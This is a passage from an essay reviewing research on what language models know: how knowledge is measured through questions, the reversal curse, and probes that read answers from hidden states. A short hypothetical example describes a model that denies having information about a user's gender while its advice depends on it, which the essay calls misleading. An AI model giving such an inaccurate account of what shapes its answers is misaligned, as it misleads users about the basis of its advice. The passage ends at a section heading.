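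| 4. User's gender, used and denied | Not from the prompt; disputed if the weights count | Disputed, and the question makes little difference |

In Case 2, Gemma can discuss buses and their manufacturers, so it passes the topic condition. Whether it knows the answer then depends entirely on *E*, the worlds that its information leaves open. If everything a probe can read counts as Gemma's information, that information favours Volvo Buses, and Gemma may know the answer. If only information that Gemma uses counts, Gemma doesn't know it. The account doesn't settle which reading is correct, so the earlier disagreement about use remains. Contextualism doesn't help either, because even under a looser standard for "know", a firm answer of "BMW" isn't a belief that Volvo Buses makes the bus.

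Berto and Hawke's version is most useful for Case 3. The notice is true, is about the museum's Sunday hours, and rules out five o'clock, so a model with this prompt is in a position to know that the museum closes at four. The older web pages in the training text don't change this, because the notice gives the current closing time. But the model answers "five", so it doesn't know. Just as we can criticise someone who missed a train while holding the timetable, we can criticise the model's answer without claiming that it knew the right time.

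In Case 4, if the prompt contains nothing about the user's gender, the model's statement "I have no information about your gender" is true of the prompt. Whether it is also true of the weights depends on how the earlier dispute about a model that treats every user as a woman is resolved. The user will probably take the statement to cover everything that shapes the advice, and on that reading it is at least misleading.

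The question-relative view can't explain the contrast between the model's advice and its denial. To choose between advice for a woman and advice for a man, the model has to distinguish the same two possibilities as when someone asks for the user's gender directly. This view therefore gives no reason to say that the model knows the answer in one case but not the other, and we have to look for the explanation in what training taught the model to say.

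## Testing knowledge by asking: encoding and recall

The obvious way to find out what a model knows is to ask it. The tester has to choose the questions and decide how many the model must answer correctly. Both choices affect the model's score a good deal, and researchers have become much stricter about them since 2019.

### One sentence for each fact

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, tested early models such as BERT, which fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text. They turned facts from existing databases into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked which word the model put there. Each type of fact had one template, so a single correct completion counted as knowing the fact. By this measure, the large version of BERT held about as much knowledge as a database that a standard program had extracted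 from text known to contain the facts.

A score from testing a model with a single wording is only a lower bound on what it knows, according to *How to Query Language Models?* (2021), because a different wording might have produced the right word. Predictions improved drastically when the prompt first gave a few completed examples.

Testing a model with a single sentence can also overstate what it knows. *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), a review, reports that BERT sometimes guessed from shallow cues in the wording, as a person might guess that someone with an Italian name was born in Italy. Its accuracy also fell sharply when researchers added irrelevant or negating words. In *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019), researchers put a misleading word before sentences that BERT had completed correctly, as in "Talk?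 Birds can ___". A person who knows that birds can fly would ignore the extra word.

These models are now of historical interest, but a one-sentence test still can't show whether a model knows a fact if it answers "Berlin" to one wording and "Hamburg" to another.

### Ten questions for each fact

Calderon and colleagues built a much larger test, WikiProfile, based on 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages. Each fact connects two things that the page names. A direct question gives the one named first in the text and asks for the other, and a reverse question does the opposite.

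Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, selected the facts and wrote the questions. It looked for facts that don't change over time and that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text. The researchers used web searches to find questions with more than one good answer, and dropped a fact if any of its questions failed this check. They dropped more than half of the 5,000 candidate facts. Finally, they inspected by hand the 237 facts on which the strongest models had all failed at least one question, and removed 43.

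Two of the ten questions test whether the model encodes the fact. In one, the model receives the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer would appear, typically about 100 words, and has to continue it. In the other, a direct question replaces the unfinished last sentence. Both prompts resemble what the model probably read during training, so a model whose weights contain the fact has the best chance of producing it. Four questions test knowledge without the passage: a direct and a reverse question, each asked once in wording close to Wikipedia's and once in conversational wording. The remaining four are multiple-choice versions of these.

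The researchers collected eight responses to each question, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded them. It marked some responses as only partly correct or impossible to assess, and the researchers left these out. If *c* responses to question *q* are correct and *i* are incorrect, the question's grade is:

*g*(*q*) = *c* / (*c* + *i*)

The model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four knowledge questions. The researchers tested 13 models, with and without thinking, and graded more than four million responses. They always measured encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks might work the fact out instead of retrieving it.

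### One fact, with invented counts

WikiProfile includes the fact that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the Scottish band Love and Money. The questions below are based on WikiProfile's, but the counts are invented.

| Question | Correct | Incorrect | Left out | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Continue the passage about the band, up to the bassist's name | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.75 |
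| Name the bassist, after reading the passage | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Direct, close to Wikipedia: name the bassist | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Direct, conversational: name the bassist | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Reverse, close to Wikipedia: name the band | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Reverse, conversational: name the band | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.63 |

The model qualifies as encoding the fact because it passes the first test, and one pass is enough. Half the responses to that test don't count, perhaps because the model continued with something sensible that wasn't a name. It fails the second test because a grade of exactly 0.5 is too low. The model doesn't qualify as knowing the fact, because it fails one of the four knowledge questions.

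If the model then answers the same four questions with thinking and all the grades are above 0.5, Calderon and colleagues would classify the fact as recalled only with thinking. If any grade stayed at 0.5 or below, they would call it a recall failure. They have separate labels for facts the model recalls directly, facts it neither encodes nor knows, and facts it doesn't encode but gets right by thinking.

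### What the models encoded and recalled

The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for six of the models.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known even with thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 |
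| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

Calderon and colleagues report that the strongest models encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts, although GPT-5.2 falls below that range. Without thinking, the same models fail to recall 26 to 34 percent of the facts, according to the paper's results section. The introduction gives 25 to 33 percent, which agrees less well with the figures for individual models. With thinking, the failures drop to 11 or 12 percent.

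The Gemma models differ mainly in size, from 1 billion to 27 billion weights. The smallest fails to encode 85 percent of the facts and the largest only 23 percent. But the share of facts that a model encodes and can't recall is higher in the largest, so when asked ordinary questions, the larger models fail to recall a good part of the additional facts they store.

The two rules create part of the gap between encoding and knowledge, because encoding requires passing only one question out of two, while knowledge requires passing four out of four. A model with a 70 percent chance of being right each time it answers any of the six questions would pass any single question about 81 percent of the time. Under these rules, it would encode 96 percent of the facts but know only 42 percent, despite doing equally well on every kind of question.

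This can't be the main explanation for the strongest models. Calderon and colleagues repeated the analysis with a threshold of 0.99, which in practice requires every graded response to be correct. The strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts, whereas the imaginary model would encode about 11 percent. So the strongest models complete the passages far more reliably than they answer the questions.

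Wording made less difference than the older research would suggest. None of the 104 statistical tests comparing the two wordings showed a significant difference. These tests compared overall success rates, so they show that conversational questions are not harder on average, but a model could still answer some facts correctly only in one wording and other facts only in the other. A rule that requires success on both wordings would then exclude both groups of facts.

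### Rare facts

Earlier researchers had found that models do badly on facts that few texts mention, and usually concluded that the models had never stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5 percent of the rare facts and 99.5 percent of the popular ones. It directly recalled 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded. The gap in recall is about four times the gap in encoding.

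Page visits are only a rough guide to how often a fact appears in training text. Even the rare facts here come from Wikipedia, which developers tend to include in training and which other websites copy. A fact reported only in an obscure local newspaper might well be missing from the weights.

### The reversal curse

The direction of the question also affects recall. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74 percent. Twelve of the 13 models showed such a gap.

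Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that a model can learn a fact in one direction and fail to recall it in the other. They invented celebrities and gave GPT-3 further training on sentences about them, such as one saying that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always before the description for some celebrities and always after it for others. When the description had come first in training, the largest GPT-3 could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time but could give the description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name had come first, it could give the description from the name 50 percent of the time but could never name the person from the description. In that reverse test, it did not assign the correct name a higher probability than a random one.

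Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, for instance Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The second figure covers only parents whom GPT-4 had already named correctly, so the gap is larger than the difference between the two percentages. The invented celebrities are better evidence, though, because far more people write about Tom Cruise than about his mother, and nobody outside OpenAI could check how often each order appeared in the training text.

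The likely cause is how models are trained. When a model reads "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", training adjusts the weights so that the words about Cruise make his mother's name more probable. That step doesn't train the model to get from her name to his. The result would be a one-way link, like the one from Michael Jordan to basketball in Beckmann's idealised transformer. Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*, support this account, since their change to the training objective raised a Llama model's accuracy on one set of reversed questions by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, propose also training on reversed text, so that the model is given each fact in both orders.

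When the prompt contains the sentence about Cruise's mother, GPT-4 has no trouble inferring the reverse. It has difficulty only when it has to recall the fact from its weights, so these errors are not failures of logic.

### Recognising what a model can't produce

Calderon and colleagues found that reverse questions are no longer harder than direct ones when the model can choose from four answers. Nine of the 13 models found the reverse questions easier, and the other four showed little difference. Random guessing can't account for this, because the researchers shuffled the options and a model that guessed at random would get more than half of eight responses right less than 3 percent of the time. They conclude that the models have the association in both directions and only fail to recall it.

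An older experiment suggests a more modest conclusion. In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained six small chat models on the same invented celebrities, then asked the models open and multiple-choice questions. The table gives the range of accuracy across the six models on questions that gave the description and asked for the name.

| Order in the training text | Open question | Choice of four names |
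| --- | --- | --- |
| Name first | 0 to 4% | 65 to 78% |
| Description first | 85 to 94% | 22 to 31% |

Surprisingly, the models in the second row could produce the right name unaided but did about as well as chance at picking it from a list.

To see why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing. The models began with one of the names in at least 70 percent of cases, and usually far more. Starting from a name works only if the training text put the name before the description, because only then can the model recall the description from the name and compare it with the question. For example, one model had been trained many times on the fact that Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but it started from another name on the list, wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer, and chose him.

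The same process would explain why offering "Oasis" as an option could help in Case 1, because the model then needs only the link from the band to the club. If the models in WikiProfile choose answers this way, their success at multiple choice isn't evidence of a link from the club to the band. This explanation extrapolates from small models with invented facts to large models with real ones, and Calderon and colleagues didn't examine how their models chose. But it accounts for both sets of results, whereas a stored two-way association would make the failures in the second row hard to explain.

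Under the WikiProfile rule, the model in Case 1 doesn't know where Oasis played their first gig, because it fails the reverse questions. Most standard theories of knowledge imply that it does know, and most people who watched it answer the direct question would agree. The rule therefore requires more than knowing a fact in the everyday sense.

### How thinking aids recall

A model that thinks can supply the missing options itself. That may be why thinking helped GPT-5 more with reverse questions (19 points) than with direct ones (12 points), which shrank the gap between the two from nine points to two. Thinking also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts (20.1 points) than with popular ones (11.3 points).

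Calderon and colleagues considered three reasons why thinking might help. It might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right. It might let the model infer the fact from other facts, or it might help the model retrieve a fact that its weights already encode. Variety can't be the main reason in models trained to think, because thinking made their correct answers more consistent as well as more common. In most of the Gemma models, which think only when prompted to, thinking made correct answers less consistent.

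Inference is harder to rule out. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that they encoded but didn't know directly, and at most 20 percent of those they didn't encode. This gap fits the view that thinking mostly retrieves stored facts, but it could also arise if thinking infers answers, because a model that doesn't encode a fact about an obscure band probably also lacks the related facts it would need to infer it. The researchers favour retrieval partly because their questions don't need several steps of reasoning, which is a reasonable argument but not a decisive one.

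In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off, sampling up to 100 answers to each of 2,000 factual questions. With thinking, the models were more likely to give at least one correct answer, and the advantage often grew with the number of attempts. They also gave some correct answers that they almost never gave without thinking. Thinking did not help more on questions that needed several steps than on simple ones.

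Part of the benefit comes from the extra computation that additional tokens give the model before it has to answer, regardless of what they say. The researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6 percent without thinking to 26.2 percent on one set of questions, and from 45.7 to 55.4 percent on another. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the extra length mattered. Normal thinking reached 27.9 and 56.9 percent, which means the repeated sentence produced most of the improvement for a single attempt. Over many attempts, real thinking was clearly better. Repeating the sentence to very great lengths made the results worse again.

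The rest comes from recalling related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while thinking, deleted any that gave away the answer, and put the others in the prompt with thinking switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of thinking over many attempts, while meaningless text of similar length did not. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when asked directly, but could after seeing a list of the first nine. Although this example is partly a matter of counting, it shows that a model can fail to recall a fact from a bare question but succeed when given related facts.

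The model's final answer was wrong more often when its thinking contained a false fact. On the first set of questions, 41.4 percent of final answers were right when all the facts in the thinking were correct, compared with 26.4 percent when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1 and 32.2 percent. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question. They didn't insert false facts deliberately, so the comparison doesn't prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers.

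Models may also be able to get better at using thinking to recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gave four models trivia questions with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction helped models trained to think recall facts, though they don't need it for mathematics or programming. Ma and Hewitt then showed that rewarding correct answers in training can improve recall further. So the strongest models might be able to recall some of the 11 or 12 percent of facts in WikiProfile that they failed to recall even with thinking.

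### What the questions can't settle

A correct completion may still be an informed guess, since a hundred words about a Manchester band in the early 1990s narrow down the possible clubs. The smallest Gemma model writes fluent English but completed only 14 percent of the facts, so fluency alone isn't enough to complete most of the passages. But a large model also knows far more and can guess much better from the same passage. Figures such as 98 percent are therefore best read as an upper estimate of what the model has stored in that form.

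Both encoding tests also run in the direct direction. They show that a model can get from the band to the club when the text leads up to it. The researchers didn't write a version for reverse questions, because the passage often contains the answer. For these questions, the tests therefore can't fully distinguish a fact that was never encoded from one that the model encoded but can't recall. The weights may link the band to the club but not the club to the band, in which case the model never had the link that a reverse question needs. The gap between directions also appeared when the researchers included facts that the models didn't encode, so its existence doesn't depend on excluding those facts, though its interpretation does.

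The number of known facts depends on which four questions the test uses. A fifth question could only lower it, and a third encoding test could only raise the number of encoded facts. One tester could reasonably add practical tasks or questions in another language. Another could drop the reverse questions, since a person who knows Beatrice Ogden's address may not be able to say who lives in 23-H. Some reverse questions also test a slightly different fact. One, worded to be unambiguous, asks which film by Paola Cortellesi premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival, and a model that knows her best-known film could answer correctly without knowing where it premiered.

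Wikipedia facts are probably not typical either, because they are prominent and the selection favoured those with one short, stable answer. The researchers warn that the results may not carry over to other sources. A hospital that wants to know whether a model has learned rare drug interactions would have to build its own test. It couldn't measure encoding in the same way without a text that the model is likely to have read in training.

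Finally, this kind of test detects only what the model states when asked. By this test, the model in Case 4 doesn't know the user's gender, because it denies knowing it every time. In Case 2, the bare question never elicits "Volvo Buses", but a passage about the bus might. Calderon and colleagues suggest that some apparently hidden knowledge may consist of facts that a model would state if the prompt were closer to the text it learned them from.

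## Reading answers from hidden states that the model does not give

The Volvo bus example in Case 2 comes from a 2025 experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, who examined the model's hidden states rather than looking for better questions. They ranked a list of possible answers to each question twice, once by the model's output probabilities and once with a probe on its hidden states. If the probe ranks the right answers higher, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

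### Ranking answers in pairs

Most tests score a single answer to each question, which can mislead. A program that picks the most probable token at each step can end up with a wrong answer, even though the model gives a right one a higher probability as a whole. A model that knows a city as "NYC" might also fail to accept "New York City". Gekhman and colleagues therefore collect many plausible answers and pair every correct one with every wrong one. The score for a question is:

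*K* = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Suppose a question has two correct answers and three wrong ones, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Score from the output | Score from the probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| B | Yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| C | No | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| D | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| E | No | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs. By the output scores, A ranks above all three wrong answers but B ranks above only E, so *K* is 4/6, or about 0.67. The probe orders all six pairs correctly, so its *K* is 1, which the researchers call perfect knowledge. The relative gap is 50 percent, because 1 is 1.5 times 4/6. *K* depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all the probe's scores by ten would not change it.

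The full definition averages *K* over every way of wording the question, then over many facts. A model has hidden knowledge of those facts if the probe's average is clearly higher than the average for every measure based on output probabilities.

Under this definition, a model knows a fact only relative to a scoring method. The model in the example has a *K* of 0.67 by one method and 1 by the other, much as an access table has different entries for different tasks. The definition doesn't determine which method, if either, measures what the model itself knows.

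### Three models and 1,700 questions

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, three open models from 2024. Each answered roughly 1,700 questions about who someone is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. These questions usually have one clear answer that is hard to guess, whereas a model guessing a country's capital has only about 200 to choose from.

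For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers at random and generated one more by picking the most probable token at each step. They added the reference answer for the 64 percent of questions where it was missing. Another model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded every answer. The researchers checked 1,080 of its decisions by hand and found it very accurate overall, though about 9 percent of the manufacturers it accepted as correct were wrong.

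They then scored the answers in four ways. The first two scores were the probability that the model would generate the answer, with and without an adjustment for length. For the third, a self-check, they showed the model the question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and recorded the probability that it would answer yes. The fourth score came from a probe.

The researchers trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly. For each question, they used the correct answer as one example and a wrong answer as the other, which they got by raising the randomness of the sampling until the model made a mistake. Taking both examples from the same question keeps the probe from succeeding by detecting familiarity, which it could do if the correct examples came mostly from familiar questions and the wrong ones from unfamiliar questions. A probe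 that detected familiarity would be little use for choosing between answers to the same question.

### What the probe ranked correctly

The probe had a higher average *K* than all three output measures for every model and every type of question. Its *K* was on average 40 percent higher than that of the best output measure, ranging from 14 percent higher for Llama to 57 percent higher for Gemma. For example, if the best output measure ordered half the pairs correctly, a probe with a *K* 40 percent higher would order 70 percent correctly.

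Gemma's scores for the maker of the Volvo B58 show how much the methods can differ. The researchers counted both "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" as correct.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Self-check | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
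| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |

The probe ranks the answers perfectly, but it gives "Volvo Buses" less than a 50 percent chance of being correct and "Volvo" only 8 percent. A user who accepted only answers with a score above 0.5 would have rejected both.

In 56 percent of questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The probe ranked the added reference answer above every wrong one in 9 percent of questions, even though the model had never produced it. The figure falls to 7.2 percent if we count only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent. Some of these cases could be luck when a question has few candidates, since a random order puts one right answer above four wrong ones a fifth of the time, but it would rarely put the right answer first among a hundred.

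Hidden knowledge had limited practical use. On average, picking the most probable token at each step gave the right answer for 21.2 percent of questions. Choosing the sample with the highest probe score raised this to 23.7 percent, little more than half of the 44.3 percent of questions that had at least one correct sample. When the researchers added the missing reference answers, choosing by the probe gave the right answer for 32 percent. Gemma had the largest gap in *K*, yet choosing by the probe improved its accuracy by only one percentage point. This is possible because a probe can order most pairs correctly and still rank a wrong answer first.

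### What the labels taught the probe

The researchers trained the probe on labelled answers, so some of the knowledge might be in the probe and not in the model. The probe learned from those labels how to read Gemma's hidden states, but the B58 question wasn't in the training set, so any information about this bus must have come from the hidden states.

However, the probe may also have learned from the labels which answers are often correct. The researchers removed training questions that also appeared in the test, but they don't mention preventing the same manufacturer from being the right answer in both sets. If "Volvo Buses" was correct for several buses in the training set, the probe could have learned to favour it without any information about the B58. The probe also outperformed the output measures on married couples, and this is unlikely to explain that result because the same answer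 rarely recurs there.

A probe may also respond to how an answer looks. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe had to choose one of four sampled answers to each question. It chose correctly for 34 of 39 questions, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only features such as the answer's length and whether it had a final-answer line chose correctly for 35. Many of the wrong answers were unfinished.

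The answers in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment are mostly short names, so their wording offers fewer clues about whether they are correct. But the wrong answers in the training set came from unusually random sampling, which can produce odd text, while the added reference answers came from a database with its own conventions. Comparing the probe with a selector that saw only the wording would be an easy and useful check, but the researchers didn't do it.

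### Recognising an answer and producing it

Gekhman and colleagues compare the answers that a model never produces to words on the tip of the tongue. Someone in that state can't retrieve a word but recognises it on hearing it, and usually rejects wrong suggestions. Gemma's self-check was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. It gave the right answer, "Volvo Buses", and a wrong one, "BMW Group", the same score of 0.980, and "BMW" scored almost as high. Gemma would have accepted two of the four wrong answers along with the right one, and only a probe could tell them apart.

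The 40 percent gap and the 9 percent figure therefore come from different comparisons. The 40 percent gap is between the probe and the self-check, which was the best output measure for every model and type of question. Both start from a supplied answer, so the difficulty of producing an answer can't explain the gap. The 9 percent figure compares ranking a supplied answer with producing it, and we would expect some difference between the two even in a person who knows the fact.

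*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) compares probes with the models' own choices on tests in which the model sees the possible answers. The probes did only slightly better on tests of knowledge, but much better on tests of reasoning, truthfulness and bias. For example, "undetermined" is the right answer to about half the questions in one test of social bias. Llama 3.1 8B chose it for 13 to 27 percent of questions, while probes on its hidden states chose it for 38 to 51 percent. These results suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Gekhman and colleagues found larger gaps, but their questions were about obscure facts and their wrong answers came from the model itself, so the findings don't contradict each other.

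Supplying the answer may also help the model recall the fact, as offering "Oasis" as an option might in Case 1. The probe reads a hidden state that comes after both the question and the proposed answer, so the words "Volvo Buses" could activate a one-way link from the company to the B58 that the question alone would not. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a researcher could start by asking Gemma which buses the company makes.

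In either case, the probe is good evidence that Gemma encodes something about who makes the B58, but much weaker evidence that Gemma knows the answer, because the ranking doesn't show that Gemma believes or uses it.

### Would a better prompt do the same?

Perhaps the facts only look hidden because the researchers asked in the wrong way. They adjusted their prompt until the models reliably gave the right kind of answer, such as a person's name for a question about marriage, but didn't look for the prompt that produced the most correct answers. They acknowledge that a carefully written instruction might work much better. The prompt also told the models to return only the answer, which kept them from thinking first, and thinking can recover facts that a model almost never states without it.

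The definition of *K* calls for testing every wording of a question, but the researchers tested only one wording of each to save computing time. With another wording, Gemma might have named Volvo Buses unaided, or the probe might have ranked it lower. "Perfect knowledge" in the results therefore means a perfect ranking for one wording.

In a different kind of task, simple changes recovered most of what a probe could read. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B whether a conclusion followed from given premises. The conclusion didn't follow in half of the 1,200 trials, but the model answered "yes" every time.

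| Method | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| The model's own answer | 50.0% |
| Output scores with an adjusted threshold | 81.0% |
| Four worked examples in the prompt | 81.4% |
| Thinking before answering | 90.2% |
| A probe on the hidden states | 89.8% |

The model outputs "yes" whenever "yes" scores higher than "no". In this experiment "yes" always scored higher, but usually by a larger margin when the conclusion really followed. The researchers therefore required a larger margin before counting an answer as "yes", which raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent without access to the hidden states. The worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect.

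Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers call hidden knowledge is already in the output scores, and that a badly placed threshold obscures it. That may explain why Gemma's self-check accepted BMW as well as Volvo. It can't explain the gap in *K*, because *K* depends only on the order of the answers, which moving a threshold doesn't change. Gekhman and colleagues' probe also ranked answers better than the self-check, which resembles the margin in the logic task. Changing the prompt or letting the model think is a stronger alternative to the probe than moving the threshold, because either can also change the order.

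If a better prompt got Gemma to answer "Volvo Buses", the probe would have correctly indicated that Gemma encodes something about the bus's maker, but calling the fact hidden would have been wrong. Gemma's answer to an ordinary prompt would be better evidence of knowledge than a probe's result, because Gemma would be producing the answer itself.

### Recall, difficulty and truth

Gekhman and colleagues built on work by Orgad and colleagues, who had found that information about whether an answer is correct is concentrated in the hidden states of particular tokens. Orgad and colleagues also reported that a model can encode the right answer while giving a wrong one, and they used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers. Such probes may be detecting other properties that often accompany a correct answer, rather than truth itself.

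One of these is successful recall. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, distinguished two kinds of wrong answer. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because its weights strongly associate him with that city, or it may name a city for someone obscure without using anything it learned about the person. To tell these apart, the researchers blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

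They then tested how well probes could tell correct answers from each kind of error, using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. For Llama 3 8B, probes scored between 0.91 and 0.93 when the errors had little to do with the person, but only between 0.58 and 0.69 when the errors came from learned associations. The probes were much better at detecting that the model was recalling something than at detecting whether what it recalled was true.

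"BMW" looks like an error from a learned association with the B58 engine. If a question also has many easy wrong answers, a high average *K* could hide the probe's failure to rank the right answer above such errors. The cases in which the probe ranked the right answer first are more convincing, because they required ranking it above the tempting errors too.

A probe that seems to detect correctness can also be detecting how hard the question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. Probes on a different model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes on the model's own. This seems to be mainly because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. On factual questions, pairs of models were both right or both wrong about 80 percent of the time.

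Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On these, a model's own hidden states had a small advantage for factual questions, typically 0.02 to 0.03 in AUC, but none for mathematics. So hidden states seem to contain some information about what that particular model can recall, but much less than an ordinary probe's success suggests.

This criticism has less force against *K*, which compares answers to the same question. A question is equally hard whichever answer is proposed, so its difficulty can't help a probe choose between "Volvo Buses" and "BMW". This comparison is the best feature of Gekhman and colleagues' design, and a good reason to take their results more seriously than a high score for a probe that judges answers one at a time.

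### Searching for truth without labels

Training a probe on labelled answers requires someone to know which answers are correct, a serious limitation when the goal is to find out what a model has learned that people haven't. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to use logic instead of labels. A clear yes-or-no question can't have both answers, so a probe that detects truth should give "yes" and "no" probabilities that add up to 1.

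For each question, such as whether cats are mammals, they ran the model on one text that ends with "yes" and one that ends with "no". They adjusted the hidden states to remove the average difference between the two endings. Then they looked for a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers that gives each text a probability of being true, with as small a loss as possible:

loss = (*p*(yes) + *p*(no) − 1)² + min(*p*(yes), *p*(no))²

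The first part of the loss penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1. The second penalises probabilities that don't clearly favour one answer. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the method was right 71.2 percent of the time. The models' own outputs were right 62.8 percent of the time, or 67.2 percent after a correction that made them choose each answer equally often. The correction alone closed about half of the gap between the outputs and the method, much as a new threshold helped in the logic task. A probe trained with labels was right 83.7 percent of the time.

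Starting prompts with wrongly answered questions lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of the label-free probe on its hidden states stayed above 80 percent. The misleading examples therefore changed the model's output without removing the information in its hidden states. They had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence comes mainly from one model.

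Another problem with the method is that a low loss shows only that the probe sorts questions consistently into two groups. The groups may not be "yes" and "no", and even if they are, the loss doesn't determine which is which. Burns and colleagues evaluated the probe using whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the problem is general. A probe can achieve the lowest possible loss by tracking only an arbitrary yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. When the question has the property, the probe gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0, and when it doesn't, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the loss is zero whether or not the probe favors the correct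 answer.

The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers tested whether the method finds them. They asked a model whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. Many of the resulting probes sorted the prompts by their last word, and their accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance. In a more realistic version, each prompt said that a character called Alice, described as an expert, thought the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's.

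The method seems to find whatever difference stands out most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method removes the most obvious difference between the two texts, their endings, and treats the next most obvious one as truth. Alice's opinion can easily stand out more than the truth. This is also a problem for the larger aim, because a model can represent what an expert thinks, what most people think and what is true, and all three may satisfy the same logical rules.

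Training a probe with labels keeps it from tracking "Banana" and "Shed", since those words are unrelated to which answers are correct. But labels don't show whether the probe detects the truth or what a well-informed author would write, because the two are the same for most questions with known answers. Levinstein and Herrmann also reported cases where probes failed to generalise, both with and without labels. Gekhman and colleagues trained and tested their probe on questions about the same four relations, which is not a hard test of generalisation. A probe that worked equally well on a relation absent from its training would be stronger evidence of a general signal for correctness.

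### Newer and larger models

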